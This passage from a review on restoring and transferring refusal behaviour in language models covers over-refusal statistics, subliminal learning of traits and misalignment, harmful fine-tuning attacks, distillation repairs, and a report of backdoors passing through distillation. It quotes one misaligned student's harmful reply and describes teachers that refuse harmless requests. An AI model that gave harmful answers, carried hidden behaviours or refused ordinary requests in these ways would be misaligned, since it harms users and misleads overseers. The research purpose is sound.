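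However, false refusals on XSTest rose from 5 to 185 of the 250 safe prompts (2% to 74%). Much of the apparent gain in safety may therefore come from refusing almost anything that sounds dangerous. Judged only by its harmfulness scores, the model would be among the best in the study.

Narrow training data may be part of the cause. *ThinkSafe* started from the same model but used harmful requests on many subjects. López-Ávila and colleagues quote its published results, which average 5.6% unsafe answers on the same three benchmarks, with only 1.2% false refusals on XSTest. The two studies also differ in training length and judges, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the requests.

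Adding harmless requests with helpful answers reduced false refusals. The false refusal rate on XSTest was 15.2% with answers from an outside dataset and 5.2% with answers that Qwen3-8B wrote itself and WildGuard checked, although unsafe answers were slightly more common with the second set. Either the new source of answers or the new check could explain the improvement.

For finer control, the team generated pairs of requests, with one on each side of the intended boundary. In one pair, the harmless request asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and the other asks for an argument that the agency enforced the policy maliciously. López-Ávila and colleagues acknowledge that whoever deploys a model chooses whether it should refuse the second request.

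They added the harmless requests from 4,986 pairs to the training data and tested the model on 1,539 pairs from a separate set. False refusals fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmful requests fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. The model wrongly refused about 443 fewer harmless requests and answered about 64 more harmful ones.

A checked version of the harmless halves had a similar effect on a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. False refusals near the boundary fell from 82.0% to 28.7%, and refusal of harmful requests fell from 85.3% to 81.0%. In Qwen3-8B, random seeds differed by at most 6.5 points on false refusals and 3.1 points on refusal of harmful requests. The drop in false refusals is far larger than that, but the drop in refusal of harmful requests is only slightly larger, so it is less certain.

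The benefit was limited to the subjects that the boundary examples covered. In the matching Qwen3-8B run, the boundary examples left XSTest false refusals at 13.2%. Unsafe answers averaged about 18% in that run, so most of the earlier gain on broad benchmarks was lost. A company that wants refusal to work across many subjects would probably need boundary examples in each of them.

### When generation stops being data-free

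Starting generation from a random token, a start token or an empty template uses no collected examples. A system prompt that names a topic doesn't either, so it still fits grade 2, but somebody has to know which topics are risky. The image generator could balance its classes automatically because the teacher's output listed them, whereas a chat model's output doesn't list harms. If the company asks the source model to write such a list, the list includes only the risks that the model generates.

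A method that uses seed examples of harmful requests falls into grade 4. An outside safety judge is a less obvious dependency on data, because the user never handles the examples it was trained on. *ThinkSafe* reports that the judge also limits the quality of the result. For instance, if it misclassifies evasive answers as refusals, those answers end up in the training data.

By this standard, the boundary-aware method is not data-free, even though a model writes its refusals. It relies on WildGuard, and its best general set of harmless examples takes its requests from an existing dataset. The company could have its original chat model check the answers instead of using an outside judge. Xu and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to grade the quality of the requests it generated, but they used Llama Guard 2 to check their safety.

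## Why unrelated text can carry a teacher's behaviour

Harmful requests are rare in generated text, but a student model may not need them to learn refusal. In subliminal learning, a student picks up a teacher's trait from text with no visible connection to it. If refusal also spreads this way, the clinic company could train its medical model on the original chat model's answers to harmless prompts. The next section covers direct tests of this idea. How likely it is to work depends on what the unrelated text carries and how similar the two models have to be.

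### Number sequences, code and reasoning traces

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave an ordinary model a trait, either through a system prompt, such as an instruction to love owls, or through fine-tuning. This teacher model then wrote text in a narrow domain, for example by continuing lists of numbers. The team discarded any output that referred to the trait, and kept a number sequence only if it matched a strict format. They then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the original model, on the remaining text without the system prompt, and tested it for the trait.

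In the main experiments, the teacher and student were both versions of GPT-4.1. The student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Students whose teacher had no favourite named that animal or tree 12% of the time, so training on numbers does not by itself explain the change. Animal and tree preferences also spread through computer code.

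Misalignment also spread. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* describes students that gave harmful answers after training on numbers from a misaligned teacher, even though the team had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* takes its title from one student's reply to a user who was fed up with her husband.

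In another experiment, a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code wrote step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. Cloud and colleagues kept only solutions that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment. A student trained on these solutions still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

The filters may have missed something, as Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American she suspected. Cloud and colleagues looked for leftover hints by reading many examples, asking language models to classify the data, and showing a model the examples in its prompt instead of training it on them. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait.

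Better evidence comes from changing the student. Training on numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed on the teacher's preference to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, but not to Qwen2.5. If the numbers had a meaning that any model could learn, Qwen2.5 should have learned it too. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did pass traits to each other. Cloud and colleagues think this is because both were developed from the same checkpoint (a saved version of a model). The 2026 journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, says the two base models must be the same "or behaviourally matched".

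### A digit classifier trained on noise

The effect also appears in a network that handles no language. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, repeated a digit experiment by Cloud and colleagues. Their network takes a small image and produces 13 numbers. Ten of these score the digits 0 to 9, and the other three are auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. Chauhan and Shah trained the teacher on handwritten digits using only the ten digit scores.

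The student started from the same random weights as the teacher. It trained only on images of random noise, and only to match the teacher's three auxiliary outputs. Its digit scores received no training, yet it classified 54.3% of real handwritten digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

This works because the same earlier layers feed all 13 outputs. Learning digits changes those layers in the teacher, which also changes its auxiliary outputs. To match them, the student has to change its own earlier layers in a similar way, and its untrained digit scores then become useful. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this on a similar network in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. Their student reached 75.2% accuracy, and 73.1% when they froze its output weights. Accuracy fell to 8.4% when they froze the earlier layers, and to 9.5% when teacher and student started from different random weights.

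### What the theorem guarantees

Cloud and colleagues proved that if the student and teacher start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are.

A linear model shows why. Let the output on input *x* be *w*·*x*, the sum of each weight times the matching entry of *x*. The student starts with weights *w*₀, and training has moved the teacher to *w*₀ + *D*. On any input, the teacher's output is therefore higher than the student's by *D*·*x*. If the student minimises half the squared gap, one gradient step of size *η* (eta) changes its weights by

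*η*(*D*·*x*)*x*

The product of this change with *D* shows whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

*D* · *η*(*D*·*x*)*x* = *η*(*D*·*x*)² ≥ 0

A square is never negative, so no choice of *x* can push the student in the opposite direction. If the two models already agree on *x*, the student does not move. Otherwise, the squared distance between them changes by −*η*(*D*·*x*)²(2 − *η*|*x*|²), which means it decreases if the step is small enough not to overshoot, with *η* below 2/|*x*|².

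In the linear model, this works for any difference *D*. In a deep network, it requires the shared start because the effect of changing one weight depends on all the others. The same change has a similar effect in two networks only if their weights are close, so the teacher also can't have moved too far from that start.

Chauhan and Shah tested how far training can separate a teacher from its student in their digit network before the transfer fails. They trained teachers with larger and larger steps while keeping the student's training the same. With a teacher learning rate of 0.001, the student reached 49.9% accuracy. With 0.01 it reached 10.4%, no better than guessing, although that teacher still classified 94.8% of digits correctly. The threshold applies only to that network and does not show how much fine-tuning would separate the clinic company's two models too far.

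### Nearer in weights but wrong in behaviour

Moving towards the teacher doesn't guarantee that the student copies a particular behaviour. Suppose alignment moved the teacher by *D* = (1, 0.5), and the student trains only on the input (1, −1). The teacher's output on that input has changed by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Every training step is a multiple of (1, −1), so the student can move only along that line. It stops at an offset of (0.25, −0.25), where its own output has also changed by 0.5.

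The student now matches the teacher perfectly on its training data, and the distance between their weights has fallen slightly, from 1.12 to 1.06. Suppose the input (0, 1) represents a harmful request and the output measures how strongly the model tends to refuse. Alignment raised the teacher's output on this request by 0.5, but distillation has lowered the student's by 0.25, so the student refuses less than before even though its weights are closer to the aligned teacher's.

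Adding a second training input, (1, 1), would make the student copy the teacher completely, because only the offset (1, 0.5) matches the teacher on both inputs. Unrelated prompts can therefore transfer refusal if together they vary in enough of the ways that refusal depends on. Armstrong and colleagues found a similar requirement for maps between models, where mathematics problems alone did not cover the refusal direction.

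Li and colleagues derive a stronger guarantee for a special case. Suppose the teacher took a single training step on one example *x*ₒ, so that *D* = *a x*ₒ for some number *a*. If the student takes one step on an unrelated input *x*ᵤ, its output on the teacher's example changes by

*ηa*(*x*ₒ·*x*ᵤ)²

This has the same sign as *a*, so the student moves in the right direction on the example the teacher learned from. Real alignment takes many steps on many examples, which adds terms that can push the student either way. Li and colleagues argue that these terms behave like noise and average out over a long training run. In their digit network, single steps were noisy but on average moved the student towards correct answers.

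Li and colleagues also tested how much the choice of prompts matters in a language model. They gave three kinds of prompt to a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct teacher with a hidden preference for cats, and trained a separate student on each set of answers. The student named cats 90.8% of the time when the prompts were random numbers, 63.1% when they were gibberish and 34.3% when they were medical questions, compared with about 3% without a biased teacher. Li and colleagues think that text from one field exercises fewer of the model's internal directions. If so, the clinic company's own medical questions would be a poor choice of prompts, although this experiment covered only one preference in one model.

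### What the student picks up

The theorem does not identify which parts of the text carry the trait or what changes inside the student. An early proposal was token entanglement, in which a model that becomes more likely to write "owl" may also become more likely to write "087" because the two tokens share directions in the layer that produces its output. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* suggests that 30,000 sampled sequences reveal enough of the teacher's probabilities for the student to learn this link, and that just putting "087" in a prompt can bring out the preference for owls.

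*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer does not need entangled tokens and traced most of it to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different biases would choose different next tokens. For example, an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving one might agree on every number in a sequence but one. Leaving these positions out of the training loss removed most of the transfer. Training a single early layer was enough for the student to acquire the trait, but small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed the transfer.

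Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked at what changes inside the student. A steering vector is an addition to the activations that changes a model's behaviour, like the refusal direction. The team computed one vector for the teacher and one for the student:

*v*_teacher = mean activation with the trait prompt − mean activation with a neutral prompt

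*v*_student = mean activation after fine-tuning − mean activation before, both with the neutral prompt

The two vectors became closely aligned during training. Removing the first from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all the transfer. Adding the second to the original model made it express the trait without fine-tuning, and undoing the change along that vector in the student removed more than half of the trait. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that some of the effect remains unexplained.

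Blank and colleagues' account also predicts which traits transfer. Across 16 animals, students mostly acquired the preferences that the teacher's vector could produce on its own (a correlation of 0.75). For four animals the vector had no effect, and students did not acquire the preference. Refusal would be a good candidate for transfer by this standard, since Arditi and colleagues could produce it with a single direction in all the chat models they studied. Blank and colleagues tested preferences, emotions and writing styles, but not refusal.

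In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found less support for the steering-vector account. When they gave a teacher its preference by adding a vector, the student learned to imitate that vector. When they used a system prompt instead, the student acquired the preference about as strongly but did not imitate the vector. Part of the conflict may come from the choice of vector. Hadley and Gultepe computed theirs from the model's activations when it was asked to describe each animal, whereas Blank and colleagues computed theirs from the system prompt. But this difference does not explain why Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on the prompted teacher's numbers.

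Chauhan and Shah attribute their digit results to representational alignment, or how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs internally. Their best evidence comes from training a student on the average of several teachers' auxiliary outputs. Adding one teacher with independent starting weights cut the student's accuracy from 64.3% to 34.8%, and with five teachers it was 19.8%. The averaged outputs still contained as much information about the digits as before, so the student apparently could no longer use it. When Chauhan and Shah moved the two networks' starting weights apart, accuracy also closely followed a standard measure of representational similarity. They did not test this in language models.

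These explanations are largely compatible. A few divergent numbers could carry the signal, and the change they produce in the student could be a steering vector. The student would need representations similar to the teacher's for the numbers to have that effect.

It is less clear how meaningful the links between numbers and traits are. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The shift in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that the links are accidents of the weights. Long and Paulo (2026) used no teacher in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*. They generated random numbers, estimated how each would affect a model's favourite animal, and left selected numbers out of the training loss. This changed the favourite animal, and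 the most effective numbers differed between models and even between random seeds of the same training recipe.

Even when the link between the text and the teacher's trait is accidental, the student's mistakes can be related in meaning to that trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that a student's preference often shifted towards colours related to the teacher's favourite, sometimes more than towards the favourite itself. This fits the steering-vector account, since similar colours probably have similar vectors. A student of a refusing teacher might likewise become more cautious in general and refuse harmless requests.

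### Whether the effect depends on LoRA

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer first rose and then fell as LoRA rank increased, and disappeared under full fine-tuning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) show in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that this rise and fall came from the learning rate, because lower ranks need larger steps. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named cats in 87% of its answers, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

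Low rank is one way to restrict how much a model can change in training. Feng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more examples than a rank-2 update to transfer the teacher's preference. Penalising large weight changes and adding more distinct examples also strengthened transfer. They suggest that all these choices favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simple way to fit many slightly unusual number sequences. The best amount of restriction may differ for a more complex trait, so low rank may not work best for refusal.

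But LoRA is not strictly necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transferring preferences with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent in Pythia-160M, a small model with 160 million parameters. Blank and colleagues had concluded that transfer in language models needs an optimiser such as Adam, which sets a separate step size for each weight.

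Nief and colleagues' other main finding is that the effect can depend on the system prompt. They trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with a system prompt that told the student it was ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers. With Qwen's default prompt it did so in 0.9%, and with no system prompt in 13.0%, compared with 8.9% before training. If refusal transferred in the same way, a model could pass a refusal test under one system prompt but fail to refuse under the prompt that the clinic company actually uses.

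### Transfer between different models

The theorem shows that shared starting weights are enough to move the student towards the teacher, but not that they are necessary. Tang and colleagues tested whether they are necessary, using small base models that differ in known ways. They trained many students on number sequences under varied settings and counted the runs in which the student favoured the target animal more than every control student did. The last column gives the median percentage-point rise in the probability of naming that animal among those runs.

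| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

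In all these comparisons, transfer occurred more often than expected by chance. Between Pythia and OLMo, 774 runs beat every control; by chance, more than 229 would do so only about one time in twenty. Transfer therefore does not require shared starting weights, but it is far weaker without them. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required training the student for so long that its general language ability suffered.

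Transfer also depended on which model was the teacher. When the students trained on the teacher's probabilities instead of its numbers, Pythia-160M passed a preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. Tang and colleagues also compared checkpoints from different stages of pretraining and found that models develop the ability to pass on a preference separately from the ability to acquire one. A failed transfer therefore does not show whether the teacher failed to pass on the preference or the student failed to acquire it.

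Results from larger models are mixed. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer through numbers between different base models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a Qwen3.6 model to count letters and had it answer everyday instructions. Another copy of the model got better at counting letters after training on those answers. A student from a different family, Nemotron, gained almost nothing, reaching 9.5% accuracy compared with 9.3% for its control.

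### Hidden signal or ordinary generalisation

Transfer between dissimilar models is easier to explain if the text contains clues that any model can learn from. Draganov and colleagues introduced a variant called phantom transfer in 2026. The teacher answers everyday instructions while holding a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, and a filter and an automated judge remove answers that hint at that preference. Students trained on the remaining answers still pick it up, even when they belong to a different model family from the teacher. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) links this transfer to the broad subject matter of the prompts.

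According to Feng and colleagues, people and language models can often identify the preference by reading the filtered answers. They cite two 2026 studies, by Conmy and by Casademunt and colleagues, that attribute the cross-model transfer to traces of the preference that remain after filtering, and their own results support this. On this view, phantom transfer is ordinary generalisation from faint evidence, much as a reader might guess where a writer lives from their choice of examples. This explanation is harder to apply to number sequences, which have far less room for such clues.

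But even numbers can carry a fairly simple signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn independently at the same frequencies as the teacher's first numbers, so only the frequencies could carry the preference. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling the numbers across answers removed most of the effect, so the signal there seems to depend more on order and context.

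Training on the teacher's probabilities transfers behaviour more directly. Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation, in which the student continued ordinary web text and was trained to match the teacher's full distribution at each token. They screened out any text that mentioned the target animal, but the teacher's preference for that animal still transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Although the text never mentioned bears, the teacher gave the word "bear" a raised probability at many positions, and the student could copy that.

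To check how much this mattered, the team matched only the teacher's most likely tokens and excluded animal names from the loss. Transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply but did not vanish. Almost no transfer remained from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. At least for that pair, most of what transferred was the teacher's visible preference for particular words.

If an aligned teacher gives refusal phrases a slightly higher probability even after harmless prompts, a student from another family could learn them by matching the teacher's probabilities. Training on harmless prompts this way could also increase over-refusal. Tang and colleagues tested only preferences for animals, trees and colours, not refusal. Sampled text alone might work for the clinic company's two models because they share a starting point, but it is much less promising for copying refusal from another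 developer's model.

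## Restoring alignment with an aligned teacher

The clinic company could try to repair its medical model using its original chat model as a teacher. It would have to choose the prompts, decide which model writes the answers, and pick a training objective, the quantity to minimise during training.

### Three training objectives

Let *p*(*v*) and *q*(*v*) again be the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the next token *v*. If the answer consists of the tokens *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the usual objectives are these sums over all positions *i*:

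imitation: −Σᵢ log *q*(*xᵢ*), on text the teacher wrote

off-policy distillation: Σᵢ Σᵥ *p*(*v*) log(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)), on text the teacher wrote

on-policy distillation: Σᵢ [log *q*(*xᵢ*) − log *p*(*xᵢ*)], on text the student wrote

Imitation uses only the token that the teacher sampled, while off-policy distillation compares the two models' probabilities for every token, and its inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the first section. On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probability only for the tokens that the student sampled. On average over the student's answers, each of its terms equals Σᵥ *q*(*v*) log(*q*(*v*)/*p*(*v*)), the same divergence with the two models swapped. Researchers call this the reverse KL and the off-policy version the forward KL.

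Suppose an answer to a harmful request can open with either a refusal or compliance. The teacher refuses with probability 0.99 and the student with probability 0.1. The forward KL is then 2.22 and the reverse KL is 3.82. The reverse KL is larger because it weights each opening by the student's probability of producing it, and the student usually complies, which the teacher rarely does. *PolicyAlign* (2026), which trains a model to follow a written safety policy, uses the reverse KL for this reason.

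The reverse KL penalizes a student less than the forward KL does for copying only part of the teacher's behavior. If the teacher refuses half the time and gives safe general advice the other half, a student that refuses 99% of the time has a reverse KL of 0.64, compared with a forward KL of 1.61. A student trained with the reverse KL can therefore lose much of the teacher's helpfulness with little penalty.

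It also matters which model writes the training text. A weakened student may begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure, here is", which an aligned teacher almost never writes, so training on the teacher's text would not show the student how to recover from that opening. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it, including openings like this one.

### Repair with prompts that are not about safety

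Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, used all three objectives to repair misaligned models. They first used LoRA to train aligned chat models to give fluent but harmful answers in one of 12 narrow areas, each combining a subject (medicine, finance or sports) with a task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarisation). The original chat model then served as the teacher and its misaligned copy as the student. They trained the student on 240 harmless prompts covering 29 topics, with five answers to each.

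All three objectives brought the students' rate of misaligned answers back to about its original level. The average fell from 75.3% to 0.4% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 70.1% to 0.6% in Qwen3-14B. Nobody had to collect harmful requests or write refusals, so the method belongs in grade 3.

The success may be due less to the teacher than to the misalignment, which was narrow and apparently easy to undo. In a separate experiment, Askin and colleagues fine-tuned misaligned models on ready-made aligned answers from a single area, without distillation. Answers from most areas brought misalignment close to zero, even when a different area had caused it.

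The team also ran the transfer in the opposite direction, with a misaligned teacher and an aligned student. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time, and the original model did so 6.7% of the time. Each cell shows the student's rate of misaligned answers, followed by the transfer ratio.

| Objective | 240 broad prompts | Mathematics problems |
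|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 57.6% (0.66) | 25.6% (0.25) |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% (0.79) | 24.5% (0.23) |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% (0.85) | 31.8% (0.33) |

These rates come from medical and sports questions, while the repair results above come from medical and financial ones, so the repaired student's 0.4% does not mean that it became safer than the original model.

For imitation and off-policy distillation, the team had removed the teacher's visibly misaligned answers. In on-policy distillation, the student never saw the teacher's text. Removing the few bad answers that the student wrote by chance during training barely changed the students' average rate across all 12 areas, which was 39.6% with this filter and 39.3% without it. This suggests that the rate did not result from the teacher reinforcing those answers.

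### The teacher sets the direction, the data set the amount

In distillation, one model can write the text while another scores it. Askin and colleagues used this to separate the effect of the teacher from that of the data. They took a Qwen3-14B teacher that was misaligned on medical tutoring and had it score text from a model misaligned on sports summaries. The student gave misaligned answers 51.7% of the time on four test areas, close to the 52.8% when the teacher scored its own text. With the sports-summary model as the teacher, the rates were 12.8% on the tutoring model's text and 16.4% on its own.

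A harder test used the same harmful examples that had misaligned the students. An aligned teacher scored 800 of them, and off-policy distillation lowered the misalignment rate from 75.3% to 3.3% in Llama and from 70.1% to 0.4% in Qwen3-14B. This works because the student learns what the teacher would have written at each position instead of copying the next harmful word, which would have reinforced the misalignment.

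The choice of data mainly affected how much behaviour transferred. Far less transferred in the mathematics runs than in the broad-prompt runs, even though the mathematics runs used 7,500 answers and the broad-prompt runs only 1,200. In a smaller comparison of off-policy distillation on mathematics, the student's rate was 28.0% with the teacher's solutions and 21.8% with textbook solutions. Askin and colleagues suggest that mathematics offers few chances to express misalignment, so the text contains few of the divergence tokens described in the previous section. If so, open-ended requests for advice would suit the clinic company better than exam questions.

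The researchers offer two explanations, neither of which they tested, for why the repair was complete while misalignment transferred only partly. The models had received extensive safety training before a brief, narrow fine-tuning, so their aligned behaviour may be easier to restore than misalignment is to instil. The broad prompts may also transmit aligned behaviour better than misaligned behaviour. The theorem on shared starting weights does not explain the difference, because both directions of transfer use closely related models.

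These figures are misalignment rates, not refusal rates. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. The team left refusals out of the total, so the rate can be low even when a model refuses far too often. For example, a model that refused 60 of 100 requests, answered 39 well and answered one harmfully would have a misalignment rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5%.

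The test prompts were also ordinary requests for advice, tutoring, critiques and summaries. A repaired model could do well on them and still explain how to make a weapon. The experiment is good evidence that an aligned teacher can restore harmlessness without safety prompts, but it doesn't show whether refusal also returns. It also doesn't show whether a student keeps useful skills, because the narrow fine-tuning hadn't taught these students any.

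### One teacher for safety and one for the task

If the clinic company trained its medical model to match the original chat model on every prompt, the model might lose its medical skill. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* by using two frozen teachers. The original model scores harmful examples, and the fine-tuned model scores task examples. The student starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, so it already agrees with its teacher on task examples.

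The method, ROPD (Routing-based On-Policy Distillation), saves work by comparing only the teacher's *K* most likely tokens one by one and treating the rest of the vocabulary as a single item. If *P* and *Q* are the total probabilities that the teacher and student give to the remaining tokens, the loss at one position is

Σ *p*(*v*) log(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)) + *P* log(*P*/*Q*)

where the sum covers the top *K* tokens. This is a forward KL. Despite the method's name, the published algorithm has no step in which the student writes text. It trains on stored examples, which makes it off-policy distillation.

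The team tested ROPD on models that an attacker had fine-tuned on a mixture of useful tasks and 1,500 harmful examples. The table shows the results when the useful task was writing database queries and both the attack and the repair used the model's own chat template. Each cell after the second column gives task accuracy, then attack success rate. RESTA, described in an earlier section, adds back a safety vector.

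| Model | Original attack success rate | After the attack | ROPD | RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.7% | 61.1% / 62.1% | 62.6% / 2.4% | 60.0% / 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.3% | 69.6% / 61.6% | 69.6% / 7.9% | 69.4% / 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2.4% | 69.3% / 63.3% | 68.9% / 5.3% | 68.6% / 5.6% |

ROPD restored safety almost fully and kept the model's task skill, although RESTA did nearly as well on Gemma. The difference was larger when the defender guessed the wrong chat template. In one case, the attacker used Llama-2's template, while the defender repaired and tested the model with a minimal one. The model had 56.6% task accuracy and a 28.3% attack success rate after ROPD, compared with 3.6% and 53.1% after RESTA.

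A user can also change the template after the repair. When Llama-2, repaired in its chat template, received requests in the minimal one, its attack success rate rose from 2.4% to 19.7%. The original Llama-2, which served as the teacher, had a rate of 18.6% in the minimal template, so the student had mostly copied its teacher's weakness. Guo and colleagues instead take the rise as evidence that the repair depends on the prompt. A better repair would need a teacher that refuses reliably in every template.

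More data did not make up for repairing in the wrong template. After repair with the full set of 6,500 examples in the minimal template, Llama-2's attack success rate in its chat template was still 26.0%, compared with 1.8% when the repair used the chat template. In the chat template, 250 harmful and 1,250 task examples were enough to lower the rate to 2.4%. A run with 750 harmful and 2,500 task examples lowered it only to 9.3%, so differences of a few points between runs probably mean little.

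The task teacher mattered less than one might expect. Training with the safety teacher alone, using only harmful examples, lowered accuracy on database queries from 60.7% to 56.3%. Using a separate teacher fine-tuned on clean task data raised accuracy to 69.2%, but this requires training that teacher first.

ROPD goes slightly beyond grade 4 because it stores answers along with its harmful prompts, though the company's original model could write those answers. The harmful training and test prompts both came from the BeaverTails dataset, and the main comparisons did not measure over-refusal.

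### A teacher that was safe from pretraining

The original chat model is also limited as a teacher because ordinary fine-tuning has already weakened its refusal once. Even a perfect repair could fail the next time the company trains the model. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for a teacher whose safety lasts longer.

They chose SafeLM-1.7B, a small model that learned about safety during pretraining, when a model first learns language. Its developers had rewritten risky web documents as safe explanations, refusals and educational articles. After the usual instruction and safety training, SafeLM stays safe through later fine-tuning. But it averages only 27.4% on four tests of general ability, compared with 48.0% for SmolLM2-1.7B, its conventionally pretrained counterpart.

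The team used SafeLM to train SmolLM2 with on-policy distillation. The student continued prompts from the rewritten documents and the teacher scored its continuations. The full objective was

0.7 × reverse KL + 0.3 × imitation of instruction data

The second term trains the student to follow instructions. Its data include two safety datasets, so the student can learn refusal from them as well as from the teacher. The team then fine-tuned each student on school mathematics and measured its average attack success rate across four sets of harmful requests.

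| Training of SmolLM2-1.7B | Before mathematics | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Usual safety training, no teacher | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| On-policy, conventionally pretrained teacher | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| Off-policy, SafeLM teacher | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| On-policy, SafeLM teacher | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The students looked similar before the mathematics training. Afterwards, only the student that had learned from SafeLM on student-written text was clearly safer than the rest, and its general ability score was still 48.2%. However, the off-policy version also used the forward KL instead of the reverse KL, so the comparison does not show whether the text or the divergence made the difference. SafeLM reached only 0.8% after the same fine-tuning, so the student did not acquire all of SafeLM's robustness.

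SafeLM could also teach larger models from another family, even though they split text into tokens differently. The training used GOLD, a method that groups tokens so that each group covers the same text in both models. GOLD compares the probabilities the two models give to tokens that are in both vocabularies. It sorts each model's remaining probabilities from largest to smallest and compares the two lists.

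For Llama-3.2-3B, the attack success rate after mathematics training was 11.6% with this method and 18.7% with the usual safety training. For Llama-3-8B, the rates were 11.9% and 16.7%. General ability stayed about the same in the smaller model and rose by 2.4 points in the larger one. Pairing tokens by position instead of aligning them raised the smaller model's rate to 23.6%, which was worse than with no teacher.

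Safety behaviour can therefore transfer between model families when the training prompts concern safety, which fits the previous section's weak results for unrelated text between dissimilar models. The benefit was limited when the team mixed harmful examples into SmolLM2's mathematics data and tested it on a different set of harmful questions. With 10% harmful examples, the distilled student gave harmful answers to 51.0% of the questions, compared with 57.4% for the student without a teacher. At 20% and above, the advantage disappeared.

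This method is far from data-free, since it needs the rewritten pretraining documents and large instruction datasets. It also needs a rare kind of teacher. Using another developer's teacher requires trusting that model, and *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) reports that a teacher that appears safe can pass a hidden harmful behaviour to a clean student.

### Steering a model into teaching itself

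A model that still refuses some requests can also act as its own teacher if it is temporarily made more cautious. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding the refusal direction to the model's activations at every token. The resulting teacher refuses almost everything. One version declined to explain how to clean a showerhead, and refusal rates on 805 harmless everyday requests ranged from 96.5% to 100% across models.

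The students did not pick up the teacher's tendency to refuse harmless requests. They refused only 1.2% to 4.0% of the same requests, compared with 1.4% to 2.2% before training. SafeSteer trains the students only on their own answers to harmful requests, so the training includes no examples of the teacher refusing a harmless one. It also limits the training to 50 tokens associated with refusal.

To find these tokens, the team has the steered teacher write refusals to harmless requests. At each of the first few positions, the 200 tokens whose probability the steering raised most get one vote each, and the 50 tokens with the most votes form the set *S*. It contains words such as "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful". The objective is the reverse KL with every other token left out:

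Σ *q*(*v*) log(*q*(*v*)/*p*(*v*)), for *v* in *S*

The full reverse KL is smallest when *q* equals *p*. With the other tokens left out, each term in the sum is smallest when *q*(*v*) = *p*(*v*)/*e*, about 37% of the teacher's probability, because the remaining probability can go to tokens outside the set without adding to the loss. The objective therefore makes refusal words more likely where the student rarely uses them, but does not train it to match the teacher's probabilities.

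A poor choice of tokens can make the model much easier to attack. When the team chose tokens using text written by the unsteered Llama-3-8B-Instruct, most of them were line breaks and other formatting. Training on these tokens raised the model's attack success rate on one benchmark from 1% to 75%.

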